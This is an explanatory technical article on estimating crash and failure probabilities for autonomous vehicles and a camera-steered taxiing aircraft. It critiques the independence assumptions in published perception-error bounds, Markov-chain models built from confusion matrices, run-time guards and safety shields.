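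To simplify the calculation, Salay and colleagues treat any 14 misses out of 55 as hazardous, consecutive or not, and assume that each such approach ends in a crash, so $c = 1$. Both choices are cautious. For instance, two separate runs of nine misses would count as hazardous but do no harm.

If every frame is an independent trial with miss probability $p$, the chance of at least 14 misses follows from the binomial distribution:

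$$m \le \sum_{l=14}^{55} \binom{55}{l} p^l (1-p)^{55-l}$$

### The published result

The test frames came from KITTI, a public data set recorded in a small city on clear summer days. Salay and colleagues selected frames with a car directly ahead and counted only misses of that car, since missing a cyclist on the pavement does not affect this hazard. They defined one difficult condition, crowded scenes with more than ten objects within 40 metres, and expected the detector to miss the car more often in those scenes.

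For each condition they took the upper end of a 99% confidence interval, using the normal approximation to the binomial. With a measured rate $\hat p$ in $N$ frames, that is

$$\hat p + 2.58\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$$

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
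| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to $m$ | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one approach in 10,000. For the exposure, Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so $h$ is 1.11/500, or about 0.0022. The product is 2.20 × 10⁻⁷, and the final bound for the detector is

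$$P(\text{crash}) \le R + 2.20 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per frame}$$

where $R$ remains blank.

The probability of two in ten million is for a single frame, which lasts a tenth of a second. An hour has 36,000 frames, so the bound is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in roughly 126 hours. Since the car meets 80 stopped cars an hour, it may hit up to one in 10,000 of them. Popov and colleagues estimate that the average German driver has fewer than one accident of any kind in 100,000 hours. The bound is some 800 times weaker than that and covers only one kind of crash. The true rate could be far lower than this upper limit, but how much lower depends on the two least trustworthy inputs.

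### Three misses in 67 frames

Nearly 90% of the bound comes from the crowded scenes, a contribution Salay and colleagues call dominant. Yet the detector missed cars slightly less often in those scenes than in the others, 4.5% against 5.2%. The crowded term is large because the sample is small. The 4.5% rate comes from three misses in 67 frames, and the allowance for sampling error more than doubles it, to 11.0%.

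The binomial tail then magnifies the difference, making 14 misses in 55 frames about 20,000 times as likely at $p = 0.110$ as at $p = 0.045$. If the test had included 1,479 crowded frames with the same miss rate, the crowded term would have been almost zero and the whole bound about nine times lower. So the published figure mostly reflects how few crowded frames with a car ahead the test included.

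Even the limit of 0.110 is too low. Salay and colleagues use the normal approximation for any sample above 30, but with only three misses the distribution is lopsided and the approximation underestimates the upper limit. The exact binomial interval at the same confidence has an upper limit of about 0.154. With that limit, the chance of 14 misses in a crowded scene rises from 0.002 to 0.036, and the total crash rate grows about 16-fold, to one crash in eight hours.

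A smaller problem is that Salay and colleagues measured the share of crowded scenes, 3.5%, over the whole test set. Only the frames with a car ahead are relevant, and 67 of those 1,546 frames, or 4.3%, were crowded. Even without any allowance for sampling error, that equals their upper limit.

All of this is cheap to repair, since a few thousand more crowded frames would do it. The independence assumption is a harder problem.

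### When the detector cannot recognise a car

The binomial formula treats the 55 frames of an approach as independent trials, but misses in successive frames of the same car are strongly correlated. An unusual load or a surface that reflects lidar poorly can make the detector miss the car in all 55.

Salay and colleagues consider the independence assumption appropriate for typical cars. For an unusual car, they expect that after one miss, the system will miss the car in all later frames too, "so the independence assumption is not valid". They suggest a separate linking formula for atypical cars, which they leave to future work.

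The effect on the numbers is easy to work out in the extreme case. If the detector either sees a given car in every frame or misses it in every frame, the chance of at least 14 misses is simply the per-frame miss rate:

$$m = 0.973 \times 0.067 + 0.043 \times 0.110 \approx 0.070$$

This is 700 times the published value and would allow 5.6 crashes per hour. The test does not rule it out, because the per-frame miss rate would be 5.2% whether the detector missed each car in 5.2% of frames or missed 5.2% of cars in every frame. A case worse than complete persistence is mathematically possible. If misses came in batches of exactly 14 per approach, a per-frame rate of 0.067 would be compatible with $55 \times 0.067/14$, or 26%, of approaches being hazardous.

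Real detectors surely lie in between, and the model's cautious assumptions cover mild clustering of misses. The tracker loses the car only after at least nine misses in a row. If misses were independent, at a rate of 0.067, such a run would occur in about one approach in a billion. The bound for ordinary scenes, 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, is far above that. But it does not cover cars that the detector cannot recognise at all. If one stopped car in 10,000 is of this kind, the published total doubles. To rule out a rate that high at 95% confidence, a team would have to test about 30,000 different cars without finding one that the detector cannot recognise.

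How low a detector's miss rate must be also depends on the assumption. Suppose the target is one crash in 100,000 hours with 80 approaches per hour, so at most one approach in eight million may end in a crash. A true miss rate of about 4.6% per frame is low enough if misses are independent, but if every miss lasts the whole approach, the rate can be no higher than one in eight million.

There is evidence that misses persist across frames. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, studied three detectors on KITTI, two that use only lidar and one that combines lidar with a camera. They call independence between nearby frames unrealistic and show a car that a lidar detector tracked for some time and then lost for three frames in a row. The detector probably lost it because the car was distant and black surfaces absorb lidar light.

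Their example also shows how assuming that misses are independent can cause errors in the car's own software. After three misses, a tracker designed for independent misses at a rate of 5% gives only an 11% chance that the car ahead is still there, while one designed for persistent misses gives 87.5%. Allowing for persistence improved tracking with all three detectors.

In simulations of one car following another, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the longest interval without a detection affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection. Even a car that detected the vehicle ahead in few frames could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short. The per-frame miss rate, which most benchmarks report, doesn't measure the length of these gaps.

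### A bound that needs no independence

One way out is to assume the worst about dependence. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, did this for a simpler car, which has no tracker and brakes fully as soon as a single frame shows an object within a set distance. It hits the object only if it misses it in every frame of a buffer zone. All $k$ frames together cannot fail more often than the best of them does alone, so

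$$P(\text{hit}) \le \min_{j=1,\dots,k} P(\text{miss in frame } j)$$

This bound holds no matter how strongly the frames depend on one another. With ten frames and a miss rate of 5% in each, the probability of missing the car in all ten is at most 0.05, whereas it would be about $10^{-13}$ if the misses were independent.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the independent product only to prove a car unsafe. They expect errors in neighbouring frames to occur together, so they treat independence as the most favourable realistic case. If a car fails its target even under independence, it would also fail under any realistic correlation. This seems the right way to use the product, and it gives a range instead of a single number. For the car in the ISCaP example, however, the range would be so wide that it could support almost any verdict.

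The safe bound requires a much better detector. In one of the paper's examples, the target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. If objects block the road less than once per 100 km, the detector may miss at most one in 1,000 at its best distance. PointPillars missed about fifty times as many on KITTI. Proving such low rates is feasible. For a target of one collision per million kilometres, if the true rates are half of what the target allows, about 16,000 independent test images and 26,500 km of road data would give a good chance of proving at 90% confidence that the rates are low enough.

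The bound also benefits from a braking rule that passengers would not tolerate, because it triggers an emergency stop after a detection in a single frame, even if that detection is a ghost. Vaicenavicius and colleagues treat ghosts as harmless in their model but acknowledge that they are not harmless on a real road.

### Seventeen missed frames, or three misses

A later model has the same difficulty in a different form. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) presents a formula for estimating an automated vehicle's mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision. The formula multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where an error would cause a crash.

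They estimated that probability from 150 hours of drone footage of German motorways, where a car spends about 20% of its time in potentially dangerous situations, such as behind a braking vehicle or within five seconds of hitting a slower one. To measure perception errors, they ran PointPillars, the same lidar detector as in the ISCaP example, on 1.4 hours of Lyft recordings. They counted only misses that could lead to severe injuries and found 17 missed frames, or 12.1 per hour. (The paper's "12.1 errors/second" is a misprint.) The resulting MTBF is 0.4 hours. For human drivers on German motorways, they calculated about 130,000 hours between severe accidents.

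The 17 frames, however, belonged to only three separate misses. Counting those instead gives about 2.4 hours between failures, six times as long. But three events are much weaker evidence than 17, and an exact upper limit on their rate corresponds to less than one hour between failures. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every frame as a new situation. They point out that one miss lasting 500 frames gives the same error rate as 100 misses lasting five frames each, although the effect on the road is very different. They planned to add error duration to the model later.

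They also assume that misses are independent of dangerous situations. They cannot show this from their data, because the situations and the misses come from different roads. The assumption would be false if the detector had particular trouble with stationary vehicles.

Oboril and colleagues describe their detector as an academic one that finds around 90% of objects, and they expect real vehicles with several kinds of sensors to do much better. Their result therefore doesn't show how safe commercial cars are. Their model can also be used to estimate how rare severe misses must be for a car to match human drivers. The car could have at most about one in 20,000 hours, roughly 240,000 times fewer than they measured.

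### The same template with a camera

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applied ISCaP to the same stopped-car scenario, but with a camera. The detector was YOLOv5, a widely available neural network, and the images came from BDD100K, a driving data set that includes night, snow and overcast weather. A learned monitor sorted the driving conditions into ten groups. It predicted unreliable detection in two of them, certain night scenes and certain overcast ones, so the researchers excluded both groups from the permitted operating domain.

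The miss term for the remaining eight groups was 0.23. Multiplied by the same exposure of 0.0022, this gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, or about 18 crashes per hour. That is over 2,000 times the published lidar figure, mostly because the camera calculation puts the per-frame rate directly into the formula, skipping the step from single frames to 14 misses. Per frame, the camera's figure is only about three times the lidar's upper limit, and it comes from much harder images.

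Skipping the step is not cautious at such a high miss rate, even though it counts every miss as a crash. With $p = 0.23$, the expected number of misses in 55 frames is almost 13, and the chance of at least 14 is about 0.40 even if the frames are independent.

The 0.23 figure may also be the wrong input. In the same paper's test on held-out images from the permitted domain, only about 0.5% of images contained a hazardous miss of a stopped car, so 0.23 may include harmless misses. The monitor caught none of the hazardous misses in that test.

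### The term left blank

All these figures concern only the calculated part of the bound. The residual term $R$ has to cover every other way a perception error could cause a crash. In the published example $R$ has to cover a great deal, because Salay and colleagues analysed only one pattern, and only misses within it. They assumed that once the detector reports the car, the reported position and speed are correct. They say that the analysis is partial and leave $R$ as an unspecified variable.

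For a complete safety case, Salay and colleagues suggest basing the list of hazards on a crash typology from the US road safety agency NHTSA. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007) sorts the 5.9 million crashes of cars and other light vehicles that US police recorded in 2004 into 37 scenarios. The most frequent is a stopped vehicle ahead, with 975,000 crashes, or about one in six, so the example at least addresses a common hazard. One of the 37 scenarios is "other", and the remaining 36 cover 99.4% of the crashes. Salay and colleagues propose basing $R$ on the other 0.6%.

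This share must be multiplied by a crash rate to give the probability of a crash. Inserted directly into the formula, 0.006 per frame would mean 216 crashes per hour. The only crash rate available comes from human drivers. At one accident in 100,000 hours, 0.6% is six in 100 million hours, which is tiny, but it describes how often *people* crash in unusual ways. Salay and colleagues name this reliance on human drivers as an assumption, along with the restriction to reported crashes.

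The typology has another limitation that would remain even with perfect crash data. Its scenarios describe how the vehicles moved, and they are broad enough to include almost any crash. If an automated car brakes hard for a ghost and the car behind runs into it, the crash counts as "lead vehicle decelerating", a scenario with 428,000 crashes in 2004. A team could therefore list all 36 scenarios without ever considering ghosts. $R$ depends on how completely the team has listed its own detector's errors, which the 99.4% coverage of human drivers' crashes doesn't measure.

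The camera paper defines the residual differently again, as the safety target minus the calculated bound, and a human expert judges whether that remainder is acceptable. The residual is therefore an allowance for unlisted hazards, not an estimate of them. With a calculated bound of 18 crashes per hour, the allowance is negative for any target a regulator would accept.

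## An aircraft that steers along the taxiway by camera

The stopped-car calculation treated the frames of an approach as a fixed series of trials. When a machine steers by camera, each error also affects the next image. An aircraft that turns right by mistake takes its next image from further right, where its vision model may be more or less accurate. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) included this feedback in its analysis of TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline and the angle at which it points. A controller then steers left, right or straight on.

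They calculated the probability of two failures. The aircraft leaves the taxiway if it strays more than eight metres from the centreline, and it becomes hard to manoeuvre if it turns more than 35 degrees away from that line.

### A table in place of the camera

Nobody can write an equation for every image a camera might take from a given spot, because light, weather and dirt all change the picture. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replaced the camera and the network in the model with a table of measured error rates, called a *confusion matrix*. It records, for each true state, how often the network reports each possible state.

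Boeing supplied 11,108 labelled images. The analysis sorts positions into five bins: centre (within 1.6 metres), left and right (up to 4.8 metres), and far left and far right (up to 8 metres). Headings fall into three bins, with "straight" covering angles up to about 12 degrees. This is the table for heading:

| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
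| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The network chose the correct heading bin for 70.0% of the images and the correct position bin for 62.4%. It placed the aircraft on the wrong side of the centreline in 8 of about 7,000 off-centre images, and it read the heading as left in 211 of the 1,972 images where the heading was right. Păsăreanu and colleagues' statement that the network makes no "blatant" errors, such as confusing the two sides of the centreline, is therefore nearly true of position but not of heading.

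### From the table to a Markov chain

A *Markov chain* is a model that moves from state to state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A confusion matrix can supply these probabilities, as in a toy example where an aircraft is either at the centre or near the edge of the taxiway. Suppose the network misreads 50 of 1,000 centre images as "edge" and 100 of 500 edge images as "centre". The controller goes straight when the network reads "centre" and makes a correcting turn when it reads "edge". An unnecessary correction at the centre takes the aircraft to the edge. A correction at the edge brings it back to the centre, while going straight there takes it off the taxiway.

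Each error rate is now the probability of a movement:

- From the centre, the aircraft stays there with probability 0.95 and moves to the edge with probability 0.05.
- From the edge, it returns to the centre with probability 0.8 and leaves the taxiway with probability 0.2.

An aircraft that starts at the centre can leave the taxiway in two moves only by making both errors in a row, with probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Longer runs require multiplying the current probabilities by the movement probabilities once per move. The chance of having left is 0.0195 after three moves and about 0.24 after 30.

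The general rule adds up all the estimates that lead to the same next state. If $\alpha(s, \hat s)$ is the measured probability that the network reports $\hat s$ when the true state is $s$, then

$$P(s \to s') = \sum_{\hat s \text{ leading from } s \text{ to } s'} \alpha(s, \hat s)$$

where the controller and the aircraft's movement determine which estimates lead where. A *model checker*, a program that computes such probabilities exactly, does the rest. The one that Păsăreanu and colleagues used, PRISM, needed less than 0.1 seconds for a run of about 30 moves. The size of the network makes no difference, because only its table enters the model.

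### Off the taxiway in three moves

The real model has 15 combinations of position and heading. An aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway, and it can do so in only two ways, one on each side. The published code makes it possible to follow the more likely one, on the right:

1. The controller turns right by mistake. This happens if the network reads the position as centre and the heading as left (0.842 × 0.304), or, rarely, if it reads the position as left. The total is 0.266. The aircraft is now right of the centreline and points right.
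2. The controller goes straight instead of turning back, with probability 0.199. The aircraft is now far right.
3. The controller goes straight again, with probability 0.172, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

The product is 0.0091. The route on the left adds less than 0.0001, because the network recognises left headings much better. So the chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves is about 0.9%. Within 29 moves, the same code gives about a 21% chance of leaving the taxiway, plus another 26% chance of turning too far.

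These percentages are far too high for any real aircraft and are not a forecast for one. In the model, one mistaken turn shifts the aircraft by a whole bin at once, whereas a real controller would get many more images during that shift. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities, and used the tables to retrain the network. They also point out that the system steers only from one waypoint to the next, so short runs are the relevant ones. They left comparing their model with simulated taxiing to future work.

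The analysis shows which errors matter. The network often confuses "far left" with "left", but the controller treats both the same, so those errors do no harm. Its errors on right headings account for nearly all departures from the taxiway within three moves. Neither fact would be apparent from an overall accuracy of 70%.

Multiplying the rates for position and heading, as in 0.842 × 0.304, assumes that the two errors are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this to keep the model simple and note that a joint table for both would be more precise. In the second move above, the network classifies the position as centre with probability 0.339 and the heading as straight with probability 0.377. Multiplying these gives 0.128, but if the same images cause both errors, the probability of both occurring together could be as high as 0.339.

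### Intervals in place of single rates

Each entry in the table has a confidence interval. In the toy example, the exact 95% intervals are 0.037 to 0.065 for misreading the centre and 0.166 to 0.238 for misreading the edge. The probability of leaving in two moves is the product of the two rates, so it lies between about 0.006 and 0.016, with at least 90% confidence.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to do the same for the full model. FACT first derives an algebraic expression for the probability of failure, with the unknown error rates as variables. It then searches the confidence intervals of those rates for the values that make the expression smallest and largest. For three moves, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the resulting intervals stay below 4% for leaving the taxiway and below 6% for turning too far. For longer runs, the expression became so complicated that FACT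 produced no answer within two hours.

Even that result required leaving out every confusion that never occurred in the data, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. For example, the network never placed a far-left aircraft on the right, but with only 398 far-left images, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%. In the one case where a comparison was possible, including the unseen confusions made very little difference.

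Păsăreanu and colleagues state that these intervals assume the images are independent samples and their distribution does not change in use. Later measurements show how much may depend on this assumption. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues report that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of images taken in bright light but in only 53.87% of dark ones. A table pooling equal numbers of both would show about 73% with a narrow interval around it, which would be too low for bright images and too high for dark ones.

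### A guard on the network

The study also tested a *run-time guard*, a check that runs alongside the network and rejects images the network will probably get wrong. The guard consists of rules about the activity of individual neurons. An automatic tool extracted these rules from a separate set of 5,554 images by looking for patterns that appeared only when the network was wrong by more than one metre or five degrees. One rule matched 755 images, and the network had erred on all of them.

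If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another. After ten rejections in a row, it hands over to a fail-safe such as the pilot. The guard passed 9,125 of the 11,108 test images (82.1%). Accuracy rose from 70.0% without the guard to 76% on the images it passed for heading, and from 62.4% to 65.8% for position.

Putting the new table into the Markov chain gives the guard's effect on the whole system:

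| Chance of failure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway within 3 moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Leaves the taxiway within 29 moves | 21% | 14% |
| Turns too far within 29 moves | 26% | 13% |

The guard more than halves the risk of leaving the taxiway over three moves, although it catches only a minority of errors. The aircraft leaves the taxiway only after three mistakes in a row, so small reductions in the error rate at each move multiply. In the test, the guard accepted 2,190 of the 3,333 wrong heading estimates, a false acceptance rate of 66%. This is close to the 63% for the two runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested. The guard also rejected 840 images for which the heading bin was correct.

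The model probably overstates how well the guard works. It treats each new photograph as independent, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of $0.179^{10}$, about three in 100 million. But if whatever made the guard reject the first image is still in view, the guard will reject the next nine too. In the extreme case, the system hands over to the pilot in 17.9% of attempts, which is safe enough but too often for the system to be very useful.

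A guard could also target the wrong errors. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), another study of TaxiNet, found that the error on a single image is a poor predictor of whether the aircraft will leave the runway. According to *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), this is because the controller can tolerate some large errors, while some small ones build up until the system fails. The 2023 study therefore trained its detector on images that lead to failure and switched to a fallback controller when the detector raised an alarm. In one test case, the aircraft failed from 18.24% of starting states with this method, down from 25.75%.

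### A shield that considers several possible positions

Unlike the guard, which checks images, a *shield* checks whether actions are safe. A shield is fairly easy to build if the aircraft's true state, meaning its position and heading, is known. In each state, it permits an action only if the risk of failure over the next few moves, assuming the best possible steering afterwards, is at most some limit $r$.

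*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) adapts such a shield to a network that makes mistakes. It uses conformal prediction to replace the network's single estimate with a set of possible states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield then permits only actions that are safe in every state in the set. If the set contains both "far left, pointing left" and "far right, pointing right", there may be no such action. The aircraft is then *stuck*, and a real one would have to stop or call for help.

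Their theorem gives a limit for perfect perception. If the shield never leaves the aircraft stuck, the risk of failure within $n$ moves is at most

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

With $r = 0.1$, the strictest setting tested, this is 96% after 30 moves, so the theorem guarantees very little even if the aircraft's position estimate is always exact.

Scarbro and colleagues have no such theorem for imperfect perception. The 95% coverage may not hold in use, because the calibration data came from a simulated robot at random positions on a taxiway, whereas a shielded aircraft's positions depend on what its shield allows. They suggest collecting new images with the shielded system, recalibrating and repeating, but they had not yet tried this or shown that it would establish the guarantee.

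This experiment also ran on a Markov model built from a confusion matrix. The shield generally made failure less likely than a shield that trusts a single estimate did. At 95% coverage the aircraft could also complete more runs, but at 99% and above the sets grew so large that the aircraft was very likely to get stuck.

### A shield that remembers

A conformal shield uses each image in isolation. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) also uses the history of actions and images. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov model with a choice of actions in which the controller cannot observe the true state. Instead, the controller keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every action and image. In an interval POMDP, the error rates are known only to lie within certain limits.

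The toy aircraft shows how this works. Suppose the belief is 90% centre and 10% edge, and the network then reports "edge". By Bayes' rule, the new probability of being at the edge is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64$$

If we use the confidence intervals above instead of the single rates, this probability lies between 0.56 and 0.71. Going straight is safe only if the aircraft is at the centre, which has a worst-case probability of 0.29. A shield that requires a 0.9 probability of safety would therefore block going straight.

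Scarbro and Mangal do this for every state at once. Calculating the exact set of possible beliefs quickly comes to require too much computation, so their shield computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. This can make the shield block safe actions but cannot make it allow unsafe ones.

### Two nested probabilities

The guarantee has an outer and an inner probability. The outer one, $\lambda$, is the confidence that the true error rates all lie within their intervals. It accounts for chance in the data collection, so better steering can't improve it. The taxiing model has 16 states and 16 possible network outputs, which makes 256 error rates. To be 95% sure of all of them, the simplest method splits the remaining 5% equally, which allows each interval a chance of only about 0.0002 of missing its true rate. If each interval had a 5% chance of missing, the method would guarantee nothing,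 because it adds the chances together and 256 × 0.05 is more than one.

The inner probability concerns the run itself, given that the intervals are right. It is built from two factors:

- $\beta$ is the shield's threshold. It permits an action only if the action is safe with at least this probability under every possible belief.
- $\gamma$ is the smallest probability that a safe action, taken in a safe state, leads to another safe state. It covers chance in the aircraft's movement, such as a gust of wind.

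At each step the aircraft therefore stays safe with probability at least $\beta\gamma$. Multiplying over $H$ steps gives the whole guarantee:

$$P_{\text{data}}\big[\,P(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H\,\big] \ge \lambda$$

The multiplication is valid even if the steps are dependent, because each factor holds given everything that has happened so far. But the error rates must stay within their intervals whatever that history is.

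The lower limit shrinks quickly. If both factors are 0.99, it falls to about 0.55 after 30 steps ($0.9801^{30}$) and about 0.002 after 300. To guarantee 99% safety over just 20 steps, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.9995 even with perfectly predictable movement. A shield that strict would probably block nearly everything, given how often this network errs.

### The limit and the observed safety

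Scarbro and Mangal compared the limit with 200 simulated runs per setting. In their taxiing model, which uses error rates measured on TaxiNet, movement is predictable enough that $\gamma = 1$, so the limit is $\beta^{20}$ for 20 steps. They chose the error rates either at random from within the intervals or by searching for the most harmful values.

| $\beta$ | Lower limit | Runs without failure, random rates | Runs without failure, harmful rates |
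|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.039 | 0.565 | 0.650 |
| 0.90 | 0.122 | 0.745 | 0.665 |
| 0.95 | 0.358 | 0.660 | 0.730 |

Observed safety exceeded the lower bound by 0.30 to 0.62. In a second test, of a simulated robot avoiding obstacles for 25 steps, the gap was 0.65 to 0.86. A gap is expected because the proof assumes that every permitted action only just meets the threshold, while most actions are safer than that.

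Still, even at the best setting, about a quarter of the aircraft failed within 20 steps. Runs counted as "without failure" include those in which the shield blocked every action and the aircraft got stuck. With $\beta = 0.95$ and random error rates, 34% of runs failed and 26.5% got stuck, so only about 40% reached the end. In two of the three rows, the supposedly most harmful error rates did less harm than random ones. Either the search did not find the worst case or 200 runs were too few to show it.

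The new shield compares more favourably with other shields. At its best setting, it failed in 25.5% of runs, compared with 35.5% for a shield that keeps a single belief based on point estimates. On the data from the 2025 study, the conformal shield could reduce failures to 12.5%, but only by getting stuck in 85.5% of runs. On the same data, the interval shield failed in 32% of runs and got stuck in 46%.

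### When the shadow stays in view

All these models assume that the network's errors depend only on the current position and heading, and that they are drawn independently for each image. A shadow or worn marking that stays in view violates both assumptions.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) had an earlier version of TaxiNet steer a simulated aircraft along a runway for 30 seconds at a time. The aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of more than 4,000 runs, which varied in weather, time of day and starting position. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft always found and held the centreline, so perception errors caused all the failures.

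On clear afternoons, the network's performance fluctuated strongly with the time of day. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the image. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. The shadow takes hours to cross the image and hardly moves during a 30-second run, so it affects every image of the run in much the same way. The aircraft also veered off completely where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines, but tyre marks had a negligible effect.

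Two other studies support this. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), the number of starting states that led to failure depended heavily on how far along the runway the aircraft started, which the Markov chain's state does not include. The 2024 reachability study describes runway markings that TaxiNet mistakes for the centreline. On some runways, a similar image is harmless at night, when lamps along the centreline are lit.

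Suppose that shadows cause all the errors in the toy example and that each shadow lasts for the whole run. The network misreads both positions in 5% of runs, only the edge in another 15%, and neither in the remaining 80%. The confusion matrix is the same as before, with 5% of centre images and 20% of edge images misread, so it is not enough on its own to tell whether errors persist. Here, 5% of aircraft leave the taxiway after two moves and the rest never leave. The Markov chain predicts that 1% will have left after two moves and 24% after 30, so it underestimates the risk in short runs and overestimates it in long ones.

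A lasting error does more harm to a shield with a memory than to one without, because the shield with a memory counts the same mistake several times. If a shadow makes the edge look like the centre, each "centre" reading multiplies the odds of being at the centre by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. Three such readings from the same spot multiply them by 107, although they contain hardly more information than one. The shield then assigns a probability close to 1 to the wrong position and permits the action that takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

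The guarantee by Scarbro and Mangal allows the error rates to change from step to step, but only within the intervals. Under a lasting shadow, the chance of a further error may rise from 20% to nearly 100%, far outside any interval calculated from pooled images. Their experiments could not reveal this problem, because the simulation also draws every error afresh. The experiments therefore test the guarantee's arithmetic but not its main assumption about perception.

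One remedy is to make the shadow part of the state. Watson and colleagues do this for lighting by building separate confusion matrices for bright and dark conditions and deriving bounds on the probability of failure that hold for any sequence of the two. This removes the error from pooling the two conditions. Within each condition, the model still treats every image as an independent draw, so each further cause of lasting errors needs its own confusion matrix, and someone has to identify that cause first. Splitting the data also leaves fewer images for each estimate, and the original set of 11,108 images had only 398 from the far left.

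Another approach is to check the table's error rates in the environment where the aircraft will operate. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) measures how well the assumed error rates hold in a new environment and combines the resulting confidence with the safety probability, again nesting one probability in another. Its two test cases were a synthetic waypoint-following task and a simulated car on a hill, so nobody has yet shown that the method would detect a shadow on a taxiway.

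## Automatic emergency braking with a learned detector

The taxiing studies gave each bin of positions a single error rate or an interval, as if the network performed equally well throughout the bin. But a detector usually performs better as the car gets closer to an obstacle. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues account for this change when they calculate the probability that a car will hit a stationary obstacle. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the true probability lies between two calculated limits.

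The car's state consists of its distance $d$ from the obstacle and its speed $v$. A camera network, YOLO11, either reports the obstacle or does not. After a report, the controller computes the time to collision, $d/v$, and a warning index

$$\frac{d - v^2/(2a)}{2v}$$

where $a$ is the strongest possible deceleration. The numerator is the distance left over after full braking, and the denominator is the distance the car covers in two seconds, the assumed reaction time of a human driver. If both quantities are below fixed thresholds, the car brakes fully. It brakes lightly if only one is, and not at all if neither is or if the network misses the obstacle. Getting within five metres counts as a collision. An obstacle is always present, so the analysis covers misses but not ghosts.

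### An interval for each bin

Cleaveland and colleagues first divide the states into bins and count how often the network detects the obstacle in labelled frames from each bin. If it detects the obstacle in 900 of 1,000 frames from one bin, the exact 95% binomial confidence interval for its detection probability in that bin is about 0.88 to 0.92.

As in Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee, the analysis divides its permitted chance of error, $\alpha_{MC}$, equally among the $|S|$ bins, so each bin's interval may fail with probability $\alpha_{MC}/|S|$. With 20 bins and $\alpha_{MC} = 0.05$, that is 0.0025, and the interval in the example widens only slightly, to between 0.87 and 0.93.

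This interval covers the average detection probability in the bin, which may be too high for the far end. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve, to all the data. For each bin $s$, they take the difference $\delta_s$ between the curve's highest and lowest values and extend the interval by that amount at both ends:

$$[\,\underline{p}_s - \delta_s,\ \overline{p}_s + \delta_s\,]$$

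The true average lies between the lowest and highest detection probabilities in the bin. If these differ by at most $\delta_s$, both are within $\delta_s$ of the average, so the extended interval covers them.

Narrow bins contain few frames, while wide bins need a large extension. Cleaveland and colleagues' first test used an artificial detector whose detection probability is 95% at 5 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 18% at 50 metres. Suppose a team has 50,000 independent frames of it, spread evenly over 50 metres, and wants 95% confidence overall. The bin centred on 35 metres then gets these intervals:

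| Bin width | Frames in bin | Sampling margin | Extension | Final interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 100 | ±0.19 | ±0.0025 | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| 1 m | 1,000 | ±0.05 | ±0.025 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 10 m | 10,000 | ±0.01 | ±0.245 | 0.24 to 0.76 |

### Limits on the probability of a collision

A second model describes the controller and the car's motion. It uses bins too, so it can't tell exactly where the car will be after the next time step. It keeps every bin that the car could reach, without assigning probabilities to them. The model checker PRISM then looks for the detection probabilities and movements that make a safe stop least likely, and for those that make it most likely. If $P_{min}$ and $P_{max}$ are the resulting probabilities of a safe stop, the theorem amounts to

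$$P_{\text{data}}\big[\,1 - P_{max} \le P(\text{collision}) \le 1 - P_{min}\,\big] \ge 1 - \alpha_{MC}$$

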